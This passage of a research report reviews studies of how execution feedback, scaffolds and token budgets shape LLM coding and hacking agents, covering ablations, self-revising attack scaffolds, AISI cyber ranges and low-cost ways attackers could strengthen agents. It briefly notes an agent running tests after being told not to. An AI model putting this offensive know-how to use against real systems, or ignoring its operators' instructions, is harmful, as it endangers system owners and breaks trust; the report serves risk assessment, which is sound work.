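In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI (2026) studied the question with much stronger models and longer tasks. They tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 from OpenAI. A model could submit an answer, keep working and submit again, up to 999 times.

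In one arm of the experiment, the software reported whether each answer was right and ended the run at the first right one. In the other, it confirmed only that it had saved the answer. In both arms, the model was invited to refine its answer or try a different approach. Each model made five runs per task in each arm. A run could use up to 30 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult problems from real software projects, and up to 10 million on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks.

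The table shows how much the success rate rose after the first submission and how many submissions it took to reach 90% of that rise.

| Benchmark | Gain without a verdict | Gain with a verdict | Submissions for 90% of the gain, without | Submissions for 90% of the gain, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 points | 16.0 points | 4 | 3 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 points | 12.4 points | 14 | 5 |
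| FrontierMath | 5.3 points | 7.5 points | 3 | 3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 points | 25.2 points | 12 | 13 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 points | 15.7 points | 3 | 3 |

On the two software benchmarks, most of the gain came without a verdict. The verdict's effect on eventual success was statistically significant on SWE-Bench Pro and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, but not on TerminalBench. The difference in speed was largest on TerminalBench, where runs reached 90% of the gain by submission 5 with a verdict and by submission 14 without one. However, among the runs that eventually succeeded, those with a verdict did not reliably reach their first right answer in fewer submissions. The verdict may have helped some runs keep searching productively instead of speeding up every run.

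This experiment tests the effect of the verdict but not of execution, because agents in both arms could run code, read errors and write their own tests on SWE-Bench Pro and TerminalBench. Agents without a verdict therefore still had most of what this report calls execution feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam the models had no tools, which may be why the verdict helped so much more there. HealthBench does not fit that explanation, because the models had no tools there either, but the verdict made no significant difference.

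The scoring also inflated the success rate of the arm without a verdict. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as solved if any submission was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. A real user would have to pick out the right answer. When the researchers scored only the first or the last submission, success rates in this arm fell on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro, where models that found a right answer tended to keep it.

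Strong models may also be prone to something like anchoring. On SWE-Bench Pro, 31% of the runs with a verdict ended because the model had submitted essentially the same answer at least three times in a row, despite feedback that each one was wrong. Only 0.3% of the runs ran out of tokens. A larger budget would have made little difference to the runs that ended in repetition unless the model tried a new approach.

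McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with several short ones using the same total number of tokens, which is close to comparing continuing with resampling. With the largest budgets, ten short runs did slightly better. At least one of them succeeded on 70.1% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks, compared with 67.3% for a single long run, and on 72.0% of TerminalBench tasks, compared with 65.7%. The single long run did better when the total budget was below 23 to 30 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro, or 5 to 10 million on TerminalBench, because each short run needed enough tokens to make progress.

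On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting one long run into several short ones. On TerminalBench, Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. The trend is weak because it rests on only six models, but it suggests that newer models benefit more from continuing their earlier work.

### Taking execution away

*To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of execution itself. The study gave two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4.5) and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.2), 200 bugs from SWE-bench, the collection of real software problems that Brown and colleagues also used. In one condition, the agents could run tests freely. In another, they were instructed in the prompt not to run tests, and the software the projects depend on was missing.

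The agents did almost as well without running tests. Averaged over both agents and two sets of 100 bugs, the success rate fell by 1.25 points, which was not statistically significant. Claude Code used less than half as many tokens. It sometimes tried to run tests despite being told not to, so Lin and colleagues repeated one set of bugs with the test commands blocked. Claude Code then solved 63% of them, compared with 67% when it could run tests. Sets of 100 bugs are too small to reliably detect a benefit of a few points.

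One reason for the small difference is that 54% to 66% of cases took only one edit, whether or not the agent could run code. Another is that the agents' own tests missed many errors. When a commercial agent's program failed the official tests, it had already passed the tests the agent chose to run in 81% to 100% of cases. More rounds of the same tests would not have caught these errors.

The bugs are also public, so the models may have seen some of the fixes in training. Lin and colleagues found that Claude Code wrote identical fixes with and without execution in 24% of cases, and Codex in 1%. That makes it unlikely that the agents were mostly reproducing fixes from memory, but they may still have known the projects well. That familiarity would reduce their need to run code, and an attacker's agent might be working on a system it doesn't know.

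### Training models to use feedback

The experiments above changed what a model could see or do without changing the model itself. Developers can also train a model on execution feedback with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when it completes a task and makes it more likely to repeat what worked. According to *SWE-RM* (2025), rewards based on execution feedback are common in recent coding agents, including Qwen3-Coder, GLM-4.5 and MiniMax-M1. The agent works on a problem in a sandbox, and tests at the end decide the reward.

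*MURPHY* (2025) describes a training method that specifically teaches the model to read errors, which a reward at the end does not. The model writes several programs for a task, and the software runs them. Each program that fails goes back to the model with its test results, and the model writes new versions until one passes or it reaches a limit on rounds. Training then gives credit for a late success to the earlier attempts that led to it. An earlier method, RLEF, also rewarded models for solving problems over several rounds of feedback.

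In the most recent example, *Let Execution Do the Teaching*, Mishra, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) trained GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, on C++ repair tasks built from compiler errors and failing tests. Their best version solved 45.2% of 26 test tasks in the first round and 61.5% within two rounds. Because the second round also gives the model another attempt, the 16-point rise does not show how much the training improved its use of feedback. A comparison with resampling would be as useful here as it is for models without such training.

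*SWE-RM* points out that the rewards in this approach can be no more accurate than the tests that produce them. Tests also give a careful solution the same reward as a clumsy one that happens to pass. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found a similar limit across the field. Systems improved themselves most where the check on their work was most reliable. Formal verifiers were the most reliable check, and a model's evaluation of its own output was the least.

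Some researchers are training models to debug programs without running them. *ReflexiCoder* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to review and correct its own program without access to a sandbox when in use. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026), the model predicts what its program would output and uses that prediction to repair the program. Training starts with real execution results because the model's early predictions are poor.

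If such training works well, the model can do part of the feedback loop internally, without running code. That might help explain why Lin and colleagues' agents did only slightly worse when they could not run tests, although nobody has checked this directly. Taking away an agent's sandbox would then reduce its debugging ability less than one might expect.

### From short tasks to long ones

HumanEval and MBPP+ put nearly everything the model needs into the prompt, so a fresh attempt starts with almost as much information as a repair. This may be why resampling does so well. On a long task, much of the information is in the environment, such as which version of a library a machine has or how a server responds to an unusual request. The agent can learn this only by running something, and it loses what it learned if it starts over.

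Arimbur's results may include a small example of feedback helping more than extra attempts would. In a trial on 50 competition problems, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash solved none on its first attempt and eight after repair. Arimbur attributes the initial zero partly to the problems' rules for reading input and printing output. An error message can reveal a mistake in following those rules, while a fresh attempt may repeat it. No one tested fresh attempts without feedback on these problems, so the eight successes might have come from the extra attempts alone.

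Restarting also loses little work when the whole product is one short function. On a task of many steps, a restart loses every step that worked, and calculations by Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show how quickly that reduces the chance of finishing. The budgets in McFadyen and colleagues' experiment are consistent with this, since short runs became competitive on SWE-Bench Pro only when each had more than two million tokens.

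Short tasks also come with tests. Olausson and colleagues gave their models the full set of tests, and note that real software projects often have incomplete specifications and lack a test for each piece of code. Without a good test, an agent may keep a wrong step and build on it. An experiment on single functions can't show how often that happens, because each task ends when the function is finished.

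The experiments on real software projects only partly fill these gaps. McFadyen and colleagues withheld the verdict but still let agents run code. Lin and colleagues prevented agents from running code, but they tested them on bugs that the agents usually fixed in one edit. Neither experiment shows how much worse a strong agent would do on a task with dozens of dependent steps if it could not read its errors.

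## Ablation experiments on hacking agents

Breaking into a system usually takes many steps that depend on earlier ones, so experiments on hacking agents can help fill the gap that the code-repair studies leave. Several research groups have kept the model fixed and removed or changed parts of its scaffold.

### An early ablation that kept the loop

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 vulnerabilities in sandboxed websites. The agent could use a browser, a command line and Python. It also had six public documents about web hacking, and its detailed instructions encouraged it to try new strategies after a failure. It exploited 11 of the 15 vulnerabilities (73.3%) at least once in five tries.

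The success rate fell to 13% without the documents and the detailed instructions. Removing just the documents or just the detailed instructions stopped the agent from exploiting any of the hard vulnerabilities.

Fang and colleagues kept the tools in every condition, because an agent without them can't interact with a website. Since the agent could always act, read the site's response and adjust, the experiment measured what written expertise adds to a model that already has a feedback loop. It added a lot for GPT-4. Even the full setup did little for weaker models, as GPT-3.5 exploited one vulnerability and eight open models exploited none.

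### Removing execution

*Co-RedTeam* (He, Fox and colleagues, 2026) went further and removed execution itself. Co-RedTeam, a system from Google and Michigan State University, divides the work among several agents that all use the same model. One agent searches the target's source code for flaws, using a code browser and reference documents on common vulnerabilities, and another critiques its findings. A planner then proposes an action, a validator checks that it makes sense, an execution agent runs it in a sandbox, and an evaluator explains the result. The planner marks the step as done or blocked and revises the rest of the plan. A shared memory stores lessons from earlier tasks.

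The experiments used three benchmarks. Cybench consists of capture-the-flag tasks. In BountyBench, agents detect or exploit flaws in real software, and in CyberGym, they must produce a working demonstration of a known flaw. The table shows the success rate with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro when one component is removed at a time.

| Component removed | Cybench | BountyBench (exploit) | BountyBench (detect) | CyberGym |
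|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 60.0% | 12.5% | 31.5% |
| Critique | – | – | 10.0% | – |
| Reference documents | 55.2% | 52.5% | 10.0% | 30.2% |
| Validation | 52.3% | 42.5% | 7.5% | 28.3% |
| Memory | 50.0% | 40.0% | 7.5% | 22.6% |
| Code browser | 47.5% | 42.5% | 7.5% | 27.9% |
| Execution | 17.5% | 12.5% | 0.0% | 14.3% |

Removing execution lowered scores the most on every benchmark. Cybench has only 40 tasks, so the smallest losses there could easily be due to chance, but a drop from 59.1% to 17.5% is too large to be chance.

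However, an agent that can't run anything loses both feedback and the ability to act on the target, which it often needs to obtain the hidden string. To isolate the effect of feedback, an experiment would have to let the agent run commands but hide the results.

The ablation may also exaggerate the value of execution, because other parts of Co-RedTeam depend on it. The evaluator, for example, is useless without results to evaluate. He and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on its own and inside OpenHands, a general coding agent that can run code but has no hacking-specific parts. Those results allow a rough check on the ablation's estimate.

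| System | Cybench | BountyBench (exploit) | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 13.6% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Co-RedTeam without execution | 17.5% | 12.5% | 14.3% |
| OpenHands | 31.5% | 42.5% | 16.9% |
| Co-RedTeam | 59.1% | 60.0% | 31.5% |

Using OpenHands instead of the model alone raised the Cybench score by 17.9 points, while removing execution from Co-RedTeam lowered its score by 41.6. Across the three benchmarks, the loss was 1.6 to 2.3 times the gain. These ratios are approximate because OpenHands differs from Co-RedTeam in many ways, but execution is clearly valuable by either measure. Without execution, the specialised parts added only 3.9 points on Cybench and nothing on BountyBench, but they added much more with it.

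He and colleagues also varied the maximum number of rounds of planning, execution and evaluation from 1 to 20. Success on Cybench rose with the number of rounds and then levelled off. Gemini 3 Pro, the stronger of the two models they compared, peaked at around 13 rounds, while Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a lower peak at around 17. The researchers conclude that stronger models use feedback more efficiently. That is plausible, but a stronger model may also make fewer mistakes to begin with, and a task with many steps takes several rounds even when nothing goes wrong.

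Ablations that remove only part of the loop show smaller losses. *APT-Agent* (2026) presents a system that automates penetration testing, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The full system succeeded in 84.3% of 70 trials. It succeeded in 71.4% without the module that corrects faulty commands, 65.7% without its memory, and 54.3% without either. The memory mainly kept the agent from repeating itself. On one target, the final step took an average of 52 rounds without memory and 3 with it.

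*A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction* (2026) tested a system on 387 publicly catalogued flaws and found that the planner mattered more than any other component, including the one that revises failed exploits. This may be because a good plan leaves less to repair.

Some failures also persist despite feedback. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) describes a system that tries to reproduce known vulnerabilities, with one model reviewing another's work. On 32 correctly installed targets, the system produced 16 valid exploits, 3 of which depended on the reviewer's comments. The comments usually fixed minor faults in one round. But when an agent had built a mock version of the vulnerable software instead of installing the real one, five rounds of comments did not correct it.

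### Improving the agent for less than $36

Attackers can do more than run an agent as they find it. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, tested five ways to improve one without outside help or a stronger model:

- **Repeated sampling:** give the agent more attempts.
- **More rounds:** let it take more actions within each attempt.
- **Prompt refinement:** after a failure, have the model read the trajectory and add advice to the task prompt, then start afresh.
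- **Self-training:** train the model on its own successful runs.
- **Workflow refinement:** have the model redesign the agent's workflow, and keep the version that does best on practice tasks.

The agent used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open model. On 36 capture-the-flag tasks from a competition for high-school students, it solved 58% with one attempt of up to 20 rounds. Wei and colleagues then allowed a budget of eight GPU-hours, costing less than $36, on Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip. The success rate rose from 58% to at least 81%, a relative increase of more than 40%.

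Part of that gain came from having more attempts, since the baseline had only one. In a fairer comparison, prompt refinement solved more tasks than the same number of plain attempts, with only one extra model call per attempt. Verma's small models did worse when they saw their own failed programs, but prompt refinement may avoid this because each new attempt starts with advice about the failure instead of the failed work.

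Extra rounds brought diminishing returns. Agents often got stuck repeating the same command, and long attempts could fill the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Training the model on just 33 of its own successful runs improved its performance on new tasks, but with longer training its attempts became more alike, so it gained less from repeated tries.

### Resettable and non-resettable targets

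The methods available to an attacker depend on what a failure does to the target. A resettable target, such as a program file on the attacker's own computer, returns to the same starting state after each attempt or can be replaced with an identical copy. A non-resettable target keeps the effects of earlier attempts. For example, a login page may lock an account after several failures, or a website may block the attacker's address. Wei and colleagues call resettable targets non-stateful and non-resettable targets stateful.

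All five methods work on a resettable target. On a non-resettable target, Wei and colleagues assume that the attacker gets one attempt, which rules out repeated sampling and prompt refinement. The attacker can still allow more rounds within that attempt, or improve the agent beforehand through self-training or workflow refinement. Improving it beforehand takes more resources, because the attacker has to collect practice tasks and test many versions of the agent. On a small budget, most of the extra risk is therefore to resettable targets.

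The boundary can shift, because an attacker may be able to practise on an emulated target first. Wei and colleagues expect attackers to build their practice tasks this way.

The experiment represented non-resettable targets only by counting the first attempt at each task. The tasks were ordinary exercises with no defender to react, so the results don't show how well a prepared agent would do against a system that locks it out halfway through.

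### Agents that revise their own scaffold

*CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends prompt refinement to the whole scaffold. The system starts with a deliberately simple agent. After a failed attempt, the model summarises the trajectory, diagnoses what went wrong and scores how close the attempt came to success. It can then edit four parts of the scaffold: the general strategy, the rules for using the command line, the software that filters what the agent sees, and a library of hacking techniques. The system makes several different revisions of the most promising agents and stops when one succeeds or after 16 attempts.

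Fan and colleagues compared this with 16 independent attempts by the original agent, so both methods had the same maximum number of attempts. NYU-CTF has 200 capture-the-flag tasks, AutoPenBench has 33 penetration tests, and CVEBench has 40 real vulnerabilities, which the agent attacks with or without a description of the flaw. The table gives the average success rate across four open models.

| Benchmark | 1 plain attempt | 4 plain attempts | 16 plain attempts | Up to 16 attempts with revision |
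|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYU-CTF | 19% | 25% | 26% | 38% |
| AutoPenBench | 32% | 44% | 45% | 66% |
| CVEBench, no description | 15% | 17% | 17% | 31% |
| CVEBench, with description | 19% | 27% | 31% | 38% |

Scaffold revision beat 16 plain attempts in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark setting, by 5.0 to 39.3 percentage points and by 13.6 on average. On CVEBench, agents that revised their scaffold without a description of the flaw did as well on average as plain agents that were given the description.

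This is better evidence for learning from failure than most of the code-repair experiments provide. Extra attempts alone can't explain the gain, because going from 4 to 16 plain attempts added only 1.4 points on average. Fan and colleagues interpret this as the original scaffold's limit. Sixteen attempts are too few to establish a limit, but an attacker would still prefer the method that succeeds sooner.

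On one competition challenge that only 4.1% of 1,096 teams had solved, the original agent used its entire budget on a dead end. After three generations of revision, the agent solved it in 18 steps.

How an agent stores its lessons affects how well it performs. Fan and colleagues also tested a method, using the model Kimi-K2.5, that kept only written notes about each target over 16 rounds. On AutoPenBench, it solved 54.5% of tasks, compared with 60.6% for plain attempts and 72.7% for scaffold revision. On NYU-CTF, it solved 43.2%, compared with 39.6% for plain attempts and 54.7% for scaffold revision.

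Revision also used 17.5% fewer tokens than 16 plain attempts. That saving may come partly from stopping at the first success, as in Arimbur's experiment. The method as tested needs a target that can be reset and a reliable check of whether each attempt succeeded, so it suits practice systems better than live ones.

### How much belongs to the scaffold and how much to the model

Ablations show what a component adds for one model, but a better model may not need it. Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*, tested this on 104 web-hacking challenges. They ran OpenAI's coding agent Codex without adapting it for hacking and compared its results with those published for two specialised hacking systems, MAPTA and PentestGPT V2, on the closest matching models.

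| Model | Codex, one pass | Specialised system | Codex, solved in either of two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.3% | 76.9% (MAPTA) | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.8% | 85.0% (PentestGPT V2) | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | – | 95.2% |

The specialised systems scored 9.6 and 5.2 points higher than a single pass of Codex. Replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.5 in the same plain scaffold raised the score by 25 points. Codex already writes scripts, runs them and reads the output, so comparing it with the specialised systems tests the extra planning, memory and search around the feedback loop, not the loop itself.

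The comparison has several weaknesses. Dhakal and colleagues did not rerun the specialised systems, and they had to repair about 40 of the challenges. The challenges are also public, so newer models may have been trained on them. The spending limit rose from $0.75 per challenge for GPT-5 to $5 for GPT-5.5, but this explains little of the improvement, because GPT-5.5 solved 89 of the 104 challenges for $0.75 or less each.

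Written guidance also seems to have lost value. In Fang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 depended heavily on documents and instructions. Codex with GPT-5 solved 70 challenges in each of two passes with its default instructions, but between 58 and 68 per pass with added security instructions. The most likely explanation is that newer models have already learned most of what such guidance contains, though the two experiments used different tasks.

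Fan and colleagues' results also suggest that specialised scaffolds can become less useful over time. With four attempts each, their simple starting agent did better than an expert-designed single-agent system in 9 of the 16 combinations, and better than an expert-designed multi-agent system in 6.

On harder tasks, specialised tools have mattered far more. In 2025, Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon University tested six models on ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. With ordinary tools, no model completed an attack on any network. With Incalmo, a toolkit that turns a model's general instructions into specific commands, the models fully compromised five networks and partly compromised four. The researchers had built some of the toolkit just for these scenarios, which probably increased its effect.

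A newer model later managed part of this without the toolkit. Anthropic compared two of its models on a simulation of the 2017 data breach at Equifax, a US credit bureau. With only standard tools, Claude Sonnet 3.5 never looked for the target machines. It wrongly concluded that its environment was too restricted and gave up, even though it could run commands and read their results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the attack with standard tools in two of five trials. However, it still made no meaningful progress on five of nine simulated networks without the toolkit.

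Evidence from outside hacking is mixed on whether scaffolds matter less as models improve. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, scores on SWE-bench ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% across scaffolds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% with Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) found no such general trend on a benchmark of questions for AI assistants. He had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold, but on the harder questions the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from structured scaffolds.

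Random variation makes such comparisons harder to interpret. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three common coding scaffolds and reran the same combinations unchanged. On 45 hard tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. There were exceptions, but which scaffold did better depended on the model. One scaffold scored 8 to 9 points below the other two with one model, and 14 points above one of them with a different model. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks would miss a real difference of about a dozen points half the time. Many of the smaller effects in Co-RedTeam's ablation are below that size, so their ranking is unreliable.

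No one has yet measured exactly how much of a hacking agent's performance comes from the scaffold and how much from the model. UK AISI states that it can't precisely separate the two in its own hacking tests. But when it gave different models the same type of scaffold, some made better use of a larger token budget than others, which suggests that this ability depends on the model.

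## Budget studies: how success at hacking tasks grows with tokens

An agent uses tokens on every turn of its feedback loop, so a larger token budget lets it run more commands, read more errors and fix more mistakes. Budget studies measure how much this helps by raising the token cap while keeping the model, tasks and scaffold the same.

### How to read a budget curve

Researchers can measure success at different budgets with a single experiment. They run every task with a high token limit, record how many tokens the agent had used when it first succeeded, and plot the share of runs that had succeeded by each point. If 30 of 100 runs had succeeded by one million tokens and 45 by ten million, the curve passes through 30% and then 45%. The horizontal axis is usually logarithmic, so each doubling of the budget covers the same distance, and a straight line means that each doubling adds the same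 number of percentage points.

AISI's token counts include what the model reads as well as what it writes, so budgets in the millions are smaller than they sound. An agent rereads the record of its work on every turn, so 100 turns with a 100,000-token record use ten million tokens. Long runs would also overflow the context window without compaction, in which the scaffold replaces older parts of the record with a summary.

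### Two simulated networks

In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, Folkerts and colleagues (2026) tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two cyber ranges that AISI built. The Last Ones simulates a corporate network and takes 32 steps to complete. Cooling Tower takes seven steps and simulates an attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical machinery.

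With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, the oldest model, completed an average of 1.7 steps on the corporate network. Claude Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8, and each generation in between did better than the one before it. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and results were still improving at the higher budget. The 59% appears to be a relative gain in steps, since 59% more than 9.8 is 15.6, and AISI reports an average of 16 steps for Opus 4.6 with up to 100 million tokens. Operators can get this improvement without technical skill by paying for more tokens.

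The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps. Folkerts and colleagues estimated that a human expert would need about 6 hours for those steps and 14 hours for the whole attack, so the remaining ten steps were slower on average. On Cooling Tower, the most recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run got past the third.

Two months later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps of the corporate network in three of ten attempts. On Cooling Tower, it got stuck in the ordinary computer systems rather than the industrial ones. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* then reported that a newer version of the model had finished both ranges.

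| Model | Token budget | Average steps on The Last Ones | The Last Ones completed | Cooling Tower completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 100 million | – | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
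| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | – | 3 of 10 | – |

Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version of Mythos Preview was more reliable on The Last Ones, because chance could easily produce three successes in one set and six in another. The effect of the budget is clearer. According to AISI, no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have reported that none could do it.

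Neither range had active defenders. The agents started with access to the network and were not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks. On a monitored network, every extra turn is another chance to get caught, so the benefit of going from 10 to 100 million tokens would probably be smaller.

### Tasks that only large budgets solve

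AISI also worked with Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes how each organisation tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of its own private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used some form of compaction.

Success rates kept rising with the token budget, and rose more for the newer models. About 8% of AISI's tasks were unsolved at 10 million tokens but solved by 50 million. Overall, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points.

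Gains of this kind soon require very large numbers of tokens. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens, and if that rate held, a 60% success rate would take about 2.4 billion in total.

At the budgets tested, however, the runs were cheap. AISI's runs averaged about $10 with the 50-million-token limit, and none reached $60. Irregular's averaged under $1 on its easier challenges and up to $20 on medium and most hard ones, but approached $100 on a few hard ones. The most expensive runs therefore cost about as much as an hour of skilled work in the earlier calculation.

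AISI and Irregular also calculated the cost per success at different budgets. On difficult challenges, it first fell as the budget grew, because very short runs almost never succeed. It then rose because the extra turns increasingly went to runs in which the agent had already made a fatal mistake or met a problem it couldn't solve. An attacker trying to minimize this cost would stop each run near the lowest point and start another, while an evaluator testing what the model can do at all has to let runs continue past that point.

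AISI attributes the early levelling-off of older models to three weaknesses: they lost track of the state of their work, recovered badly from failures and planned poorly over long tasks. With more tokens, they mostly repeated the same mistakes. But the older models' progress had slowed rather than stopped. McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models they examined on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, including one from April 2025, were still improving at 50 million tokens.

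AISI says its samples were large enough to show the trend but too small to give precise success rates. It also cites METR results suggesting that the trend may not hold for all software engineering tasks.

### A test in which extra tokens hardly helped

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports quite different results from tests that government AI institutes ran on two open models, called Model E and Model F. The UK, the European Union and Australia ran the hacking tests, using Cybench's 40 professional-level tasks and InterCode's 79 much easier ones. Each model made ten attempts per task with up to 2.5 million tokens, and some runs had up to 5 million. The researchers calculated how many attempts would have succeeded under smaller token limits.

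On both benchmarks, the gains from extra tokens became small before the budget reached one million. On InterCode, they slowed sharply after about 150,000 tokens, and Model F had passed a 50% success rate by 125,000.

Doubling the limit of 2.5 million tokens on Cybench made almost no difference to Model E's success rate, even though the model had used up its budget in about 81% of its failures. Running out of tokens was therefore a poor sign that Model E needed more of them. Model F hit the limit in only 19% of its failures, because it usually gave up long before.

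The agents spent some of their tokens repeating tool calls instead of acting on the available feedback. Model E made exactly the same call at least three times in a row in 28.9% of its runs, and Model F did so in 12.4%. Some obstacles were also beyond the agents' control, such as a missing internet connection, which a larger budget can't fix. An automated review of the InterCode runs flagged problems with internet access in almost every hard task, along with missing programs.

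Repeated attempts were more useful than long ones. Model E succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others on 39 of the 79 InterCode tasks (49%), and Model F did so on 45 (57%). An agent that solves a task 30% of the time has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. Ten attempts of 125,000 tokens each would use 1.25 million tokens, half of what the exercise allowed for a single attempt. A flat budget curve therefore shows that longer attempts don't help, but it gives little information about how much an attacker could gain by making more attempts.

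The exercise also removed either the command-line tool or the Python tool. Neither change had a statistically significant effect on success, because the agents ran one tool through the other, but this workaround used more tokens. On InterCode, losing the Python tool increased token use about 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F. With a tight budget, the same change might have reduced success much more.

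### Model, task or scaffold?

Differences between models probably explain most of the disagreement. In the same type of scaffold, the newer models AISI tested gained more from large budgets than the older ones. The repeated commands in the joint exercise also fit the weaknesses that AISI saw in older models. Larger budgets do help on Cybench when the models are stronger. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of more recent models, found that success on Cybench rose with both tokens and money, although some models gained much more than others.

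The benefit of a larger budget also depends on the task. In the same study, higher spending did not reliably improve scores on a benchmark of defensive security work, where Claude Opus 4.8 got the top score at a lower cost than other models. Longer tasks also need more tokens. For each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI looked at the successful run that used the fewest tokens, and found that this minimum rose with the time a skilled person would need. An agent needs roughly thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long one and billions for a week of work. Many InterCode tasks take only a few steps, so a larger budget could not help much. The Last Ones is much longer, and AISI now thinks it would take an expert about 20 hours.

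Less evidence supports the scaffold as the explanation for the difference. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) compared scaffolds on Terminal-Bench, the set of command-line tasks that McFadyen and colleagues also used. Most of the gap between a faster and a slower scaffold disappeared when the slower one had more time. Small open models, by contrast, levelled off at lower scores even with larger budgets. So on those tasks, the scaffold mainly affected how fast an agent reached its limit, while the model had more influence on the limit itself. A scaffold without compaction could still impose its own limit by running out of room for the agent's record.

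These comparisons can't separate the effect of a model's age from the effects of its size or training. The joint exercise used two open models that the institutes did not name, while AISI tested models that were among the strongest available. Running Models E and F on AISI's tasks, in AISI's scaffold and with 50 million tokens, would show how much of the difference comes from the models.

### Newer models that need fewer tokens

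Newer models make better use of large token budgets, but results from reverse engineering show that they can also need much smaller ones, so hacking can become more effective without becoming more expensive. Reverse engineering means working out what a program does from its compiled form, without the source code. Attackers often have to do this before they can find a flaw in commercial software.

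For *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) wrote 19 programs from scratch so that no model could have seen them in training. They compiled these into 262 versions, many protected against analysis, and set six tasks for each. A version counted as solved only if the agent completed all six. In one part of the study, they ran the models without safeguards or spending limits and varied the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it acts.

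| Model | Effort setting | Solved in one attempt | Output tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Medium | 5.8% | 28,900 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Maximum | 55.8% | 241,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 82.1% | 321,100 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Low | 52.3% | 20,700 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 72.2% | 34,200 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Maximum | 88.0% | 69,700 |

Extra effort helped every model, but switching from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra helped more. At medium effort, Astra scored 16 points higher than Sol did at maximum effort, with a seventh of the tokens. These token counts cover only the text the models wrote, so they look far smaller than AISI's budgets and can't be compared with them directly.

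Astra also cost less money than Sol. When Spence and colleagues ran the public versions of the models in one simple scaffold, an attempt cost $13.50 on average with Astra and $42.50 with Sol. GLM-5.2, the weakest of the eight models, cost $26.60 per attempt and scored 0.21 out of six points, so a high cost does not indicate ability. However, Astra's safeguards often blocked the work, and only 181 of its 262 attempts could count towards its score.

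Other tests of models released since September 2026 had similar results. OpenAI says Astra was significantly more token-efficient than Sol in the company's own cybersecurity evaluation. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, and its successful runs cost substantially less at the same price per token. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group.

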